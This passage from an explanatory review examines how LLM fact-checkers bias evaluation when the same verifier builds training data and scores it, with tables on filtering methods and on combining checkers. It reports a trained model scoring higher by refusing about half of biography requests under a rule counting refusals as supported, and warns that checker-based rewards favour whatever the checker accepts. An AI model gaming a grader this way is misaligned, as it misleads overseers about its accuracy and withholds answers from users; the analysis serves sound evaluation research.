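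Suppose 70% of the claims in a set of answers are true, and the checker passes 85% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. After it removes the claims it rejects, 91% of the remaining claims are true. But if the same checker grades this filtered text and repeats its verdicts, the measured accuracy is 100%. A second checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes would give 79%, which the correction for error rates turns back into 91%. A trained model writes new claims instead of repeating the filtered ones, so the real effect should be smaller than in this extreme case.

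Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used much the same pipeline for both jobs. In one of their methods, Evidence Rewrite, the small model Qwen 3 4B answers training questions, GPT-4o-mini checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the training text keeps only the supported ones. GPT-4o-mini also verified the claims when they evaluated the trained models, although GPT-4 did the splitting. These are the shares of claims it judged supported:

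| Training method | Verifier used to build the data | WildHalu | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human-written answers | None | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| FLAME: the model's own answers, unfiltered | None | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | GPT-4o-mini | 80.1% | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | None (GPT-5-mini tests recall) | 84.2% | 56.2% |

Evidence Rewrite beats FLAME by seven to eight points, and some of that lead might come from claims that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts both when building the data and when scoring the answers. But using the same verifier twice is unlikely to explain the paper's main result, because Recall Rewrite did best without using GPT-4o-mini to build its data. Recall Rewrite keeps a claim if the model can repeatedly recall it, without checking whether the claim is true.

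Becker and colleagues could test how much of Evidence Rewrite's gain is real by grading the same answers with a verifier from another company and having people label a sample from each trained model. If the lead over FLAME shrank, the difference would be a rough estimate of the shared verifier's contribution. They suggest using several teacher models or human audits to separate such effects.

A separate grader wouldn't fix a scoring rule that favours refusals. Recall Rewrite's average score on the biographies is 76.4%, far above the 56.2% in the table, because that score counts a refusal as fully supported and the model refused 252 of 500 requests. The model also produced only about half as many supported claims as the one given ordinary training. Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more cautious model rather than better writing at the same length.

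Using the checker as a reward is riskier than using it once as a filter, because every round of training favours whatever the checker accepts. This makes it even more important to have a grader with different weaknesses. Seo and colleagues describe several training methods that use a checker as a reward, mostly a small one because large ones cost too much to run so often.

### Remedies and their limits

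The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of claims from each chatbot. If a chatbot is 90% accurate, 300 human labels are enough to estimate its factual precision to within about 3.4 percentage points. Adding FacTool's verdicts on a very large number of further claims, and combining the two sources as efficiently as possible, would narrow this margin only to about 3.0 points. A checker that passed 98% of true claims and 10% of false ones would narrow it to 1.8. The true margins are slightly wider, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. An ordinary checker saves very little human labelling when the aim is to score an accurate chatbot, and is more useful for finding errors.

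Several unlike verifiers can help, but the benefit depends on how their verdicts are combined. Take two checkers with FacTool's error rates and a correlation of 0.26 between their mistakes:

| Rule | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are right, if 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 15% | 22% |
| Flag if either checker objects | 92% | 24% | 17% |
| Flag only if both object | 68% | 6% | 39% |

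A cautious medical editor might choose the second rule, and a newsroom with little time might choose the third. Neither rule removes the errors that both checkers accept. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of strong and weak models were barely correlated (0.07), but a majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On a second set of pairs, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding judges that make different errors helps only if those judges are also accurate enough. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes didn't beat a simple majority on any of eight factuality datasets.

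Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they are both wrong about the false one. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text verdicts. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as they would if they firmly held the same false belief.

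Using the same model version in every comparison keeps the checker's mistakes the same but doesn't reduce them. Researchers can store an open model, but a commercial provider may withdraw the version they used. An old model's knowledge also goes out of date, which matters if the checker skips searches. When the version has to change, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same claims and saved evidence to see how much of a change in scores comes from the checker.

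Publishing the evidence lets other people find mistakes that the models share. *LLMPEDIA* releases every verdict. It searches only for the subject's name, so the wording of a claim can't bias the search towards pages that seem to confirm it. But its human audits cover only 129 verdicts, too few to estimate separate error rates for the three model families it compares.

People who inspect evidence can be misled too. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research the questions online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, though not overall. Annotators who label claims for a comparison should therefore probably see the evidence,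 including any against the checker's verdict, before they see the verdict itself.
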